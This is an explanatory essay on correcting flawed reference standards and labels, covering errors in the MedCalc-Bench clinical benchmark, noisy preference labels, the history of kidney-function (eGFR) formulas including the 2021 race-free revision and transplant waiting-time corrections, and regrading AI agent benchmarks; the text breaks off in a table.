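Its builders used GPT-3.5 to match patients with scores and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts. Scripts then calculated the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found errors at each stage. GPT-4 apparently mistook hemoglobin for albumin, a different blood protein. One script counted part of a coma score twice. In another case, the task was to apply a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

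The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate every test answer five times without seeing the original label. They generally accepted a new label if at least four of the five runs agreed, which gave them labels for 887 cases. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 couldn't be answered from the notes. Together, these make up 27.3% of the full test. The true share could be higher, because the count treats all 160 unresolved cases as correct.

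Three physicians then calculated the answers for 50 cases on which the old and new labels disagreed strongly. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in 10. The new labels were much better, but 13 of the 50 still differed from the physician's answer. Each physician worked alone, so some of those 13 differences may be the physician's mistakes.

To test how the labels affect training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the same 4,593 cases and rewarded each for matching the labels. One copy trained on the original labels and the other on the recalculated ones, with everything else the same.

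| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recalculated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with recalculated answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Before training, both copies scored 28% on the physicians' cases, so the original labels still helped, but less than half as much. Many of them were correct, and even a wrong label can reward a model for using the right format.

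The 13.5-point difference on the physicians' cases overstates the effect on a typical case, because the researchers picked cases where the labels disagreed. It also amounts to only about seven patients. The published 95% interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, appears to reflect how much the scores varied over the last third of training. It doesn't seem to account for how the result might change with different patients or if the whole training run were repeated, so the real uncertainty is larger.

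The 887 cases give a broader but less independent comparison. Gemini produced both the test answers and the recalculated training labels, so the second copy is marked correct when it repeats a mistake it learned from Gemini. On three related medical tests, two of them later revisions of MedCalc-Bench, the second copy's advantage was about one point.

The original labels also made other models look worse than they were, as had happened with the benchmarks that researchers corrected. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower on the 887 cases when graded against the original labels than against the new ones.

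### When a preference label is wrong

A reviewer can't recalculate a preference the way a physician can recalculate a bleeding score, but some preference labels are still clearly wrong. The false 10s in UltraFeedback contradicted GPT-4's own critiques, so Argilla could identify them without deciding what makes a good response. Other labels favor a response that contains a false statement, like the one about business etiquette in Japan, and a reviewer can check the facts.

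Many disagreements are harder to classify. Suppose 82% of labels favor response A. Perhaps 90% of people prefer A and 10% of the labels are slips, or there are no slips and 18% of people really prefer B. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so no number of labels can distinguish them. Asking the same people again would help, because a slip will often change the second time and a real preference usually won't. This doesn't work as well with an AI judge, which may repeat the same mistake every time.

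An independent reward model can identify doubtful labels, but its disagreement with a label doesn't show which is right. Djuhera and colleagues used one to score the pairs in several public datasets. In UltraFeedback and three similar datasets, it agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. Removing the disputed pairs from UltraFeedback raised the average score of a Llama model trained on it from 51.4 to 52.9 across 14 tests. The same model had scored 50.1 before any preference training, so the filter roughly doubled the benefit of that training. The removed pairs probably included errors, near-ties and pairs where the choice was a matter of taste.

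How often a judge agrees with the labels can also depend on which quality it scores. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, rescored 500 random pairs from the binarized UltraFeedback dataset. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels. A third scorer, trained to judge safety, agreed with 45.2%, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

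The study concludes that the labels reflect one particular balance between helpfulness and safety. The 45.2% figure doesn't mean that more than half of them are wrong. The evidence for a conflict between helpfulness and safety is fairly weak, since the figure's 95% range runs from about 41% to just under 50%. Many ordinary prompts also raise no safety issue, and on those the safety scorer's choice may mean little. Still, developers who replaced the labels with ones that favor safety would be changing what the dataset measures rather than correcting an error, much as KDIGO did when it raised its cutoff for children.

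A preference pair also needs a winner, even when neither response is good. In one RM-Bench item, a user asks how to beat his wife in checkers. Both responses refuse to help and warn against violence, yet one is labeled as better in the answer key. Ye and colleagues allowed "not available" as an answer when a patient's notes were insufficient, and preference datasets could similarly record a tie.

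Land and Bikel suggest that subjective pairs are bad test items but may still be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples. That is reasonable if the choices came from many people with different tastes. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored every response, so its biases affect the whole dataset and don't average out.

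## Replacing a standard, with kidney function as the case

Unlike preferences, kidney function has a reference method, so researchers can check a proposed formula against measured filtration before hospitals adopt it. The kidney standard has changed several times since 2005. Laboratories recalibrated the blood test for creatinine, a new formula appeared in 2009, and in 2021 US laboratories began replacing that formula with one that doesn't use race.

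### When the creatinine scale changed

In the early 2000s, two laboratories could report different creatinine levels for the same blood. Many of them calculated eGFR with a formula from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) Study, a trial in people with kidney disease:

eGFR = 186 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

Creatinine values are in milligrams per deciliter. The formula was fitted to the scale of the one laboratory that tested the trial's 1,628 patients. When a national program began aligning all creatinine tests with a common reference material, the formula had to be adjusted to match.

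Levey, Coresh and colleagues (2005), in *Expressing the MDRD Study Equation for Estimating GFR*, worked out the change from blood that the trial had kept frozen:

1. They retested 253 of the old samples in 2004 with the same method. The results were 4.56% higher than the original ones.
2. They compared this method with another that gave accurate results on the reference material.
3. They combined the two corrections and found that a creatinine level on the new scale was 0.95 times the trial's original result.
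4. They put this conversion into the formula:

186 × (creatinine / 0.95)^−1.154 = 175 × creatinine^−1.154

Only the constant changed, from 186 to 175. But a laboratory that recalibrated its test and kept the old constant would report every eGFR about 6% too high. A patient whose eGFR should be 57 would get 60.6 and no longer fall below the cutoff for kidney disease. NKDEP, the US government's kidney education program, warned laboratories to use the 175 version only with recalibrated tests.

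Researchers could not re-express the 1976 Cockcroft–Gault formula in the same way because its original blood samples were not available. When Levey, Coresh and colleagues (2006) tested it on the MDRD patients with recalibrated creatinine in *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values*, only 60% of its estimates fell within 30% of measured filtration. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 raised that share to 83%. The re-expressed MDRD formula reached 90%, but researchers had fitted it to these same patients, which gave it an advantage. The factor of 0.8 also corrects for differences between the two studies other than creatinine calibration, so it may not suit other patients. Doctors still use Cockcroft–Gault to adjust the doses of several drugs, according to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*.

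Long-running studies had to convert their old results too. For *Creatinine versus cystatin C for renal function-based mortality prediction*, researchers in New York retested 100 stored samples. The new results were 0.056 lower on average, which they considered too small to matter, so they left their main data unchanged. Near a creatinine level of 1.0, however, that difference changes eGFR by about 7%, slightly more than the MDRD correction. They sensibly repeated their main analysis with corrected values.

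Another group converted its data but may have applied the wrong formula afterward. *Associations between dairy food consumption and chronic kidney disease in older adults* gives this conversion for an Australian cohort's early blood tests, in micromoles per liter:

new creatinine = 1.086 × old creatinine − 26

An old result of 100 becomes 83, while 300 stays at 300. The correction therefore changes results most for people with healthy kidneys, unlike the MDRD laboratory's correction, which multiplies every result by 0.95. A conversion that works for one laboratory's test can be wrong for another's. The paper also prints the MDRD formula with the constant 186, which belongs to the old scale. If the researchers used that constant, they counted some people with kidney disease as healthy, but the mistake may be only in the write-up.

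### The 2009 formula and its race multiplier

In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, published a formula that was more accurate than MDRD in people with near-normal kidneys:

eGFR = 141 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The "min" and "max" terms let the curve bend at κ. If creatinine is above κ, the "min" term equals 1 and only the steeper "max" term has an effect. Below κ, only the "min" term does.

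Take a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.8. Dividing by 0.9 gives 2, so without the race term his eGFR is

141 × 2^−1.209 × 0.993^55 = 141 × 0.433 × 0.680 ≈ 41

If his record lists him as Black, the formula multiplies the result by 1.159 and gives 48. KDIGO classifies 45 to 59 as stage 3a and 30 to 44 as stage 3b, so two men with the same age and blood result would be in different stages of disease because of their recorded race.

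*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* traces the multiplier to data in which Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured filtration. A formula without a race term would have underestimated their kidney function. Many researchers assumed that differences in muscle mass explained the pattern, but the formula contains no measurement of muscle and applies one average difference to everyone listed as Black.

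The race data were also rough. Staff in the MDRD Study, whose multiplier was 1.212, assigned each patient's ethnicity without explicit criteria, "probably by examination of skin color", according to Levey and colleagues. Only 197 of the 1,628 patients were African American.

### Three options in 2021

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's six criteria: whether laboratories could run the test consistently, how easily they could adopt the change, how diverse the underlying data were, how closely estimates matched measured filtration, how the change would affect care and research, and how well the approach served patients.

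The simplest option was to delete the multiplier and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, as some hospitals had already done. A second was to fit a new formula to the same data without using race. The third was to add cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends much less on race.

The refitted creatinine formula has the same form as the old one but slightly different coefficients:

eGFR = 142 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

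The values of κ are unchanged, and α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. For the man in the example, this gives

142 × 2^−1.200 × 0.9938^55 = 142 × 0.435 × 0.710 ≈ 44

| Formula | Man's eGFR if Black | Man's eGFR if not Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 48 (stage 3a) | 41 (stage 3b) |
| 2009 with the multiplier deleted | 41 (stage 3b) | 41 (stage 3b) |
| 2021 | 44 (stage 3b) | 44 (stage 3b) |

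The developers compared these options with measured filtration in 4,050 people from 12 studies, 579 of them Black. A positive error in the next table means the estimate was too high.

| Formula | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured, Black participants | Within 30% of measured, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009 with the multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
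| 2021, creatinine | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Deleting the multiplier and refitting the formula both leave the same gap of about 7.6 units between the median errors for Black and White patients. Refitting can't close the gap because a formula that uses only age, sex and creatinine must give the same estimate to a Black patient and a White patient who match on all three. Refitting can only change how the error is divided between the two groups, as with the earlier dosing model, which could not distinguish its two groups.

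The new formula's errors for Black patients and for other patients depend on each group's share of the data used to fit it. About 31.5% of the people in that data were Black, compared with roughly 13% of US adults. A dataset that matched the population would have produced smaller errors for other patients and larger ones for Black patients. The developers tested this by varying the weight of Black participants from 0% to 100%. Each group's error changed, but the gap between the groups stayed the same.

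Adding cystatin C reduced the gap to 3.0 units and made the estimates more accurate for both groups. But *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* points out that the test is relatively expensive and many places don't offer it. The task force recommended that all US laboratories switch immediately to the refitted creatinine formula.

The measurement scale for cystatin C also changed, in 2010. A Swedish cohort had been tested before then, and its cystatin C values tended to be lower than those from recalibrated tests. *Shrunken pore syndrome in relation to morbidity and mortality* corrected these values using the usual relationship between cystatin C and creatinine in 142,978 other patients. This avoids retesting old blood, but it assumes that the relationship was the same in both groups.

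### The objection to the new formula

A standard should agree with its reference method, and by that test the 2021 creatinine formula is not clearly better than the one it replaced. It turned an overestimate of 3.7 in Black patients into an underestimate of 3.6. For other patients, the median error grew from 0.5 to 3.9, and fewer of their estimates fell within 30% of the measured value.

Partly for this reason, Europe has not followed the United States. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of the test in people with diabetes, reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 formula without a separate value for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. That choice keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans, but for Black Europeans it amounts to deleting the multiplier, the least accurate of the race-free options. The man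 in the example therefore has an eGFR of 44 in the United States and 41 under the European recommendation. Researchers who combine patient records from both places need to know which formula produced each number.

Defenders of the 2021 formula reply that its typical errors are small compared with the 30% margin that doctors accept for many decisions. They also object to using race, a social category, in a calculation about one person's body.

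An estimate of kidney function that is too high can delay a diagnosis, a referral or a place on the transplant list, and Black Americans already have much higher rates of kidney failure. An estimate that is too low brings these steps forward, but it can also lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or cause a doctor to withhold a useful drug. Under the new formula, non-Black patients bear more of the risk of a late diagnosis.

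The case for the 2021 creatinine formula rests mainly on the decision to stop using race, so the accuracy figures don't settle this argument. The figures do support measuring cystatin C when a few units of eGFR could change a decision.

The errors also depend on how the researchers measured filtration. When they adjusted for differences between measurement methods, the 2009 formula no longer overestimated filtration in Black participants and underestimated it in other participants, but the gap between the groups did not change. The evidence is therefore stronger for the size of the gap than for which group's estimates are correct.

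### Projected diagnoses and drug doses

If applied to all US adults, the new formula could give a new diagnosis of chronic kidney disease to 434,000 Black adults (95% confidence interval 350,000 to 517,000), according to an estimate from a national health survey with 44,360 participants. Deleting the multiplier would have had a larger effect. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* puts the increase at 981,038 Black adults, although the two projections don't define the disease in exactly the same way.

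The change for non-Black adults is larger in absolute terms because there are more of them. The developers projected that the number with an eGFR below 60 would fall from 14.8 million to 11.3 million.

Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* reports that some 222,000 Black adults may need to avoid or take lower doses of certain drugs, including drugs for diabetes, seizures and bacterial infections. About 1.47 million non-Black adults may no longer need a dose adjustment. If the new formula overestimates their filtration, as it did in the validation data, some of them would receive too much of the drug. Fewer prescriptions than this will probably change, because doctors also consider other facts about a patient and calculate some doses with Cockcroft–Gault.

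The share of people who change stage depends heavily on the population studied. Healio's *Race-free eGFR equations may reclassify Black adults into more advanced CKD stages* (2024) reports that in the US Military Health System, 45.8% of Black adults with stage 3 to 5 disease moved to a more advanced stage, and 44% of a non-Black comparison group moved to a milder one. But *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports that in a Dutch cohort, the 2009 and 2021 formulas agreed on whether a person had kidney disease in about 99% of cases.

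These results are compatible. Most people in a general population have an eGFR far above 60, so a change of a few units doesn't affect their diagnosis. The military study counted only people with reduced kidney function, whose stages are narrower, and many of them are probably close to a boundary. A hospital that wants to know how many of its patients will be reclassified should recalculate their eGFR instead of using a percentage from another population.

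### The kidney failure risk equation

Like PREVENT, the kidney failure risk equation uses eGFR on a continuous scale, so its result changes even for patients who stay in the same stage. It predicts whether someone will need dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. Its most common version uses age, sex, eGFR and the amount of the protein albumin in the urine. Each 5-unit fall in eGFR multiplies the predicted rate of kidney failure by about 1.74.

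The 55-year-old man's predicted risk therefore changes even though his kidneys and urine test are the same as before. If he is Black, the drop from 48 to 44 raises it by roughly half. If he isn't, the rise from 41 to 44 lowers it by about a quarter.

Researchers fitted this equation to eGFR values from an older formula, so they need to compare its new predictions with how many patients develop kidney failure. A related analysis of 62,000 adults in eight US cohorts, reported by the medical news outlet AJMC, compared how different eGFR formulas relate to kidney failure and death in Black and non-Black people. Combining creatinine and cystatin C worked best for comparing risk between the two groups. This suggests that cystatin C could also make the risk equation fairer, but only a test of the equation itself would confirm it.

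### Referrals and visits at Stanford

A change in eGFR helps patients only if it changes their care. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) examined whether care changed at Stanford Health Care, which adopted the 2021 formula on December 1, 2021. Stanford's computer system calculated the new values automatically, so doctors received them without having to do anything differently.

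The study covered 547,194 adults who had a creatinine or cystatin C result between January 2019 and September 2023. It used an interrupted time series, a method that extends the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterward. The researchers fitted a model of this form to 18 quarters of data:

expected rate = exp(a + b × quarter + c × share of the change in effect + d × median wait for a visit)

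The third term was 0 before the switch and rose in steps to 1 over nine months, because some clinics adopted the formula later than others. The last term accounted for crowding at kidney clinics, where the median wait had grown from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023. The effect of the new formula is exp(c), the ratio of the rate with it to the rate without it.

| Black patients, per 10,000 per quarter | With the 2021 formula | Estimate if the old formula had stayed |
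|---|---|---|
| Referrals to a kidney specialist | 34 (95% interval 29 to 39) | 38 (28 to 53) |
| Visits to a kidney specialist | 188 (175 to 201) | 189 (165 to 218) |

Neither rate changed detectably, and the same was true for other patients. The formula did lower Black patients' eGFR, by 10% on average, and moved 18% of their measurements to a more severe stage. But 58% of all stage changes were between the two mildest stages, where a doctor would seldom refer a patient on eGFR alone.

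The study could have missed a moderate effect on referrals. The ratio for Black patients was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 1.23, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 43% to a rise of 23%. Only 5% of the patients were Black, and at the observed rates they had about 39 referrals per quarter, a number small enough to vary a lot by chance. The results for visits are more precise and rule out a rise of more than about 17%.

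Cusick and colleagues also didn't examine prescriptions or transplant eligibility. A fixed threshold probably affects those more than it affects a doctor's decision about a referral, which depends on many other facts.

### Correcting time on the transplant list

The US transplant list uses such a threshold. Adults usually start to accumulate waiting time once they are on the list with an eGFR of 20 or lower, or when they begin dialysis, whichever is earlier. More waiting time gives a patient higher priority for a kidney from a deceased donor.

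The race multiplier delayed this starting point. For a 55-year-old Black man, the 2009 formula gives an eGFR of 20 at a creatinine level of about 3.7. The 2021 formula gives 20 at about 3.5, where the 2009 formula gives almost 22. If his eGFR falls by 2 units a year, he reaches the threshold about ten months earlier under the 2021 formula. The difference could be years for someone whose kidneys are failing more slowly.

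The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the list, corrected this in two steps. In July 2022 it banned formulas with a race term. In January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients already on the list who would have qualified sooner without that term, and to request the missing waiting time for them.

Hospitals had to prove that each patient qualified. A patient qualified if an old eGFR was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2023). Some laboratory reports had printed both values, one for Black patients and one for others, and hospitals could submit those. Otherwise, they could recalculate the result and submit both versions. Staff had to search old medical records for the evidence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

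*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) gives the official count of waiting-time corrections. By January 3, 2024, OPTN had processed 14,701 corrections for 13,528 patients. The median gain was 1.7 years, a quarter of the corrected registrations gained more than 2.9 years, and the largest gain was 21 years. Another 781 requests remained unprocessed for reasons such as a missing date, a missing laboratory value, or patient ineligibility. All 230 active kidney programs confirmed that they had reviewed their lists.

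Most of that work came late. Howell's (2023) *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* shows that only 12 of 232 programs had confirmed they were finished halfway through the year. The work continued after the deadline because people who join the list later may also have old results that qualify. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received 51,061 years of waiting-time credit, according to HealthDay. The average was 2.4 years each, above the median because a few people gained very large amounts.

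HealthDay's figures come from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (March 2026), which compared transplant rates before and after the correction among 181,314 candidates. The correction was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group that employs some of the researchers. Transplants from living donors didn't change significantly in either group (HCPLive, 2026). This supports the idea that waiting time caused the increase, because a living donor usually gives a kidney to a particular person. Other changes in the transplant system could also have contributed.

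A patient who rarely saw a doctor may have no old creatinine result to recalculate, and a better formula can't help that patient prove an earlier date under the rules. Hospitals also differed in how consistently they used the corrections, according to Boston Medical Center.

In *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, Poff (2025) therefore proposed that each program document which records it searches, such as those from its own laboratory, outside laboratories and dialysis centers, and tell patients whether it found any evidence. Programs must also have a procedure to confirm each candidate's race, since only people registered as Black qualify. So a correction meant to remove race from the calculation depends on an accurate record of race, which can be difficult to establish for people with several ethnic backgrounds. The board approved the rules in June 2025, and they took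 effect that September (OPTN, 2025).

### Machine-learning models trained on the old values

No published study seems to have retested a machine-learning model trained on eGFR values from the 2009 formula using the 2021 formula instead. Retesting would be worthwhile for models like RetiKid, which was trained to detect an eGFR below 60 from retinal photographs.

For a 55-year-old man who isn't Black, an old eGFR between about 57 and 60 becomes 60 or higher under the new standard, so his label changes from "kidney disease" to "healthy". For a Black man of the same age, an old eGFR between 60 and about 66 falls below 60, so his label changes from "healthy" to "kidney disease". A model trained on the old labels might therefore miss disease in Black patients and raise false alarms in others.

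Researchers could test this by recalculating the labels and rescoring the model's saved predictions, without taking new photographs. They should report the results separately by race, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall score. They would still need a sample of patients with measured filtration to learn whether the model detects kidney disease itself.

### Why most stored values can be recalculated

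Hospitals normally store the creatinine result itself, along with the patient's age and sex. The 2021 formula uses only these three values, so a short program can update millions of records. Oximeter records usually lack the original signal needed for a similar correction.

Even a record that contains only the old eGFR may be enough. If it also gives the person's age, sex and race, and the formula was the 2009 version, the calculation can run backward. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9,

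creatinine = 0.9 × (141 × 0.993^age × race factor / eGFR)^(1/1.209)

The race factor is 1.159 for Black patients and 1 for everyone else. For the Black man with an eGFR of 48, solving the old formula for creatinine gives a level of 1.8, and the new formula then gives an eGFR of 44. Rounding hardly affects this result, because an original value anywhere from 47.5 to 48.5 would lead to a new eGFR between about 43.4 and 44.4, still below the boundary at 45.

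The calculation fails if the laboratory reported a high eGFR only as "above 60", or if nobody recorded which race factor it used. Guessing the wrong factor changes the result by about 16%. Creatinine results from before the recalibration also need a conversion specific to the test the laboratory used. The New York researchers could work out their conversion because they still had frozen blood samples.

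## Updating the models, scores and records that relied on the old version

A hospital that recalculates its stored eGFR values still has risk models, thresholds and reports that used the old ones. Each needs its own update, and the right method depends on whether anyone kept the raw inputs, whether each old value matches exactly one new value, whether the error differed between groups, and how much harm a wrong output could do.

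| What relied on the old version | Preferred update | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | Recompute it from the raw measurement | Convert it to the new scale, or mark it as an old value |
| Decision threshold | Count the people who change sides, then keep or reset it | Use the reference method for people close to it |
| Model that uses the measure as an input | Test it on revised inputs, then recalibrate or retrain if it fails | Keep giving this model the old version for now |
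| Model trained on the measure as a label | Recompute the labels and retrain | Withdraw it, or state that it predicts the old version |
| Benchmark score | Regrade the saved responses | Run the model again, or withdraw the score |

Old values can be converted only if each has a single counterpart on the new scale. An eGFR reported only as "above 60" doesn't, so it is better to mark it as an old value than to guess the new one. If the error differed between groups, each group needs its own conversion, and the records must include each person's group.

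Whether to keep using an affected output until it is corrected depends on how much harm an error could do. A researcher can leave an old average in a draft for a month, but a hospital should switch off a dose calculator that may be calculating too high a dose for some patients.

### A worked example with three updates

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to predict each patient's risk of kidney failure within two years and refers everyone with a risk of 10% or more to a specialist. A patient with a true filtration rate of 30 has a 10% risk, and the odds of kidney failure double with each 5-unit fall in that rate. The hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B. In both groups, true rates follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, so 159 patients in each group are below 30 and need a referral.

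The old filtration formula was accurate for group A and read 5 too high for group B. The developers gave the model each patient's group, so it learned to compensate:

predicted odds = (1/9) × 2^((30 − reading)/5) × (2 if in group B)

These predictions are correct for both groups until the laboratory adopts a new formula that is accurate for everyone. Readings in group B then fall by 5, but the model still doubles that group's odds. A patient in group B with a true rate of 33 has a real risk of 6.8%, and the model now predicts 12.8%.

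If the hospital does nothing, it refers everyone in group B whose true rate is below 35. That is 309 people, 150 of whom don't need a referral.

Suppose the hospital recalibrates the model instead. It finds that the model predicts about 154 cases of kidney failure when only 113 occur, so it multiplies everyone's odds by 0.68 to make the totals match. Using the recalibrated model, the hospital now refers patients below 27.2 in group A and below 32.2 in group B.

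To retrain the model, the hospital recomputes its past patients' filtration rates with the new formula and fits the model to their known outcomes. With enough data, the extra factor for group B disappears.

| Update | Referred in group A | Referred in group B | Patients missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 159 | 309 | 0 | 150 |
| Recalibrate everyone together | 100 | 218 | 59 | 59 |
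| Retrain | 159 | 159 | 0 | 0 |

The recalibrated model predicts the right number of cases and refers the right number of patients, 318, so an overall check would not reveal a problem. But it misses 59 people in group A, whose predictions were correct before the hospital adjusted them. If missing a patient is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, recalibrating is worse than doing nothing.

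The hospital could get the same result as retraining with less work, either by recalibrating group B alone, halving its odds, or by continuing to calculate the old formula for this one model. Keeping the old formula is a useful stopgap, but not if the hospital dropped it because of what it contained, such as a race term. Both options require a record of each patient's group. If the model had inferred the group from address and language, there would be no single factor to remove, and retraining would be safer.

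### How real kidney-risk models responded

A model can sometimes be left unchanged when the measurement it relies on is updated. In *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation*, Créon, Magnani and colleagues (2026) tested the equation on 27,125 patients in Stockholm. They kept the equation as it was but gave it eGFR values from EKFC, a newer European formula, instead of the CKD-EPI formulas that Europe currently recommends. The median eGFR from creatinine fell from 45 to 42. The equation's ranking score stayed between 0.95 and 0.97, and the equation remained almost as useful for deciding on referrals and preparing for dialysis.

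The researchers also compared predicted risks with actual outcomes using the calibration intercept, which is 0 when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high. For two-year predictions from creatinine, the intercept was −0.07 with the old formula and −0.02 with the new one. For predictions from cystatin C, it improved from −0.40 to 0.00.

The five-year predictions from creatinine were too high with both formulas (intercepts of −0.58 and −0.57). The equation doesn't allow for patients who die before their kidneys fail, as 30.6% of these patients did within five years. That problem was much larger than the effect of changing the creatinine formula.

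This is good evidence for hospitals with similar patients, but the two formulas can differ by up to 25 units for some individuals. The study also didn't test the 2021 American formula, which moves eGFR in opposite directions for Black and other patients. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the 2009 and 2021 formulas in 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam. Estimates of heart risk were virtually identical, although eGFR fell in participants of African ancestry.

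Other studies have recalibrated the kidney failure equation for new populations. The equation has the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(score)

The score combines the patient's data, and S is the share of patients with an average score who avoid kidney failure over the period. Recalibrating changes S but not the score. For British primary care, *The Kidney Failure Risk Equation for prediction of end stage renal disease* raised the five-year value of S from 0.9365 to 0.9570. This lowered the predicted risk from 6.4% to 4.3% for an average patient, and from 48% to 36% for a patient with ten times the average rate of kidney failure. Predictions improved for low-risk patients but became somewhat too low for high-risk ones.

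The British value didn't suit every British patient. *Investigation of end-stage kidney disease risk prediction in an ethnically diverse cohort* studied people with type 2 diabetes in a city and found that they needed a value of 0.8998, which gives an average patient a risk of 10%. That value cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk by more than half compared with the earlier British version. Some of the difference may come from the study's definition of kidney failure, which was mainly an eGFR below 10.

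Recalibration can also make predictions worse. *An independent validation of the kidney failure risk equation* found this for some versions of the equation in Korean patients, although the scores for how well it ranked patients by risk hardly changed. A hospital should therefore test a recalibrated model on patients whose data it didn't use for the recalibration.

The equation's errors differed between White and South Asian patients, so *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease* first recalibrated it separately for each group. Recalibration improved the predictions but couldn't change the weight of each input, so the researchers fitted a new model in which the effects of eGFR and urine albumin depend on ethnicity. In the invented example, a separate constant for group B was enough only because the old formula's offset was the same at every filtration rate.

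### What regrading can and can't fix

A benchmark score seems easier to update, because evaluators can regrade saved responses. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* that regrading isolates the exact effect of the scoring change, since the responses stay the same. Regrading can't repair a fault that occurred while the model was writing its responses.

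RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test, cuts off a model's output at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before it reached an answer, so its saved responses were empty and Berriche and colleagues had to generate new ones. When they removed the cutoff and gave the model enough room to finish, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

Regrading can also introduce a new error. Scoring software often has to find the answer within a longer response, and Berriche and colleagues compared different rules for doing this. The choice of rule changed the scores of eight of the ten models they tested, by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. An evaluator who tried a new rule on only one or two models could easily miss a failure that large.

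### Conversations that HAL never graded

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, November 2026) audited two public rankings of AI agents. One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), includes an airline test in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with two programs that turn a model into an agent: Tool-Calling, which was written for this test, and Generalist, which is meant for many tests. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the booking database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could reasonably conclude that a general-purpose agent does worse at specialized work.

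The grader ran only after a conversation formally ended, either because the agent called a closing tool or because the simulated customer replied with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a final message and exited before either happened, so HAL graded 98% of the Tool-Calling conversations but only 51% of the Generalist ones. It recorded the ungraded conversations as failures.

Liu replayed the saved actions from the ungraded conversations and applied the benchmark's scoring rule. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. An agent that does nothing can pass these, because the rule mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%.

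The result is therefore strong evidence that HAL had graded the two programs differently, but weaker evidence that they are equally capable. Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, down from eight, although some of the remaining gaps are too small to be meaningful.

The audit found two other errors in HAL. In 70 of 134 runs, software had counted the cost of the model's work twice. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. HAL had also mixed the grader's actions with the agent's in 68% of the airline records. The grader checks a result by carrying out the correct solution itself, and the software had saved those steps as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records, the agent never used a tool, but the record still contains a complete correct solution. Anyone who trains a model on these records is partly training it on the grader's solutions.

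These extra actions also caused a mistake in the audit. Liu used them to tell which conversations HAL had graded, but at first looked for them only at the end of each record. They were in the middle of 73 Generalist conversations, so the first report, in September, wrongly counted those as ungraded. Liu posted a correction in November.

HAL had already withdrawn the results of a third program, Few-Shot, because its worked examples included tasks from the test. Regrading couldn't have made those scores valid, since the agent had seen the answers before it started.

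### Three regrades of τ²-bench

The second ranking, τ²-bench, tests customer-service agents in several industries and provides a command for regrading old conversations with newer scoring code. Liu ran the command on saved files and got very different results in three of the test's areas.

| Area | Cause of the change | What users were told | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected scoring code | Old and new scores are not comparable | 4 of 136 pairwise orderings reversed |
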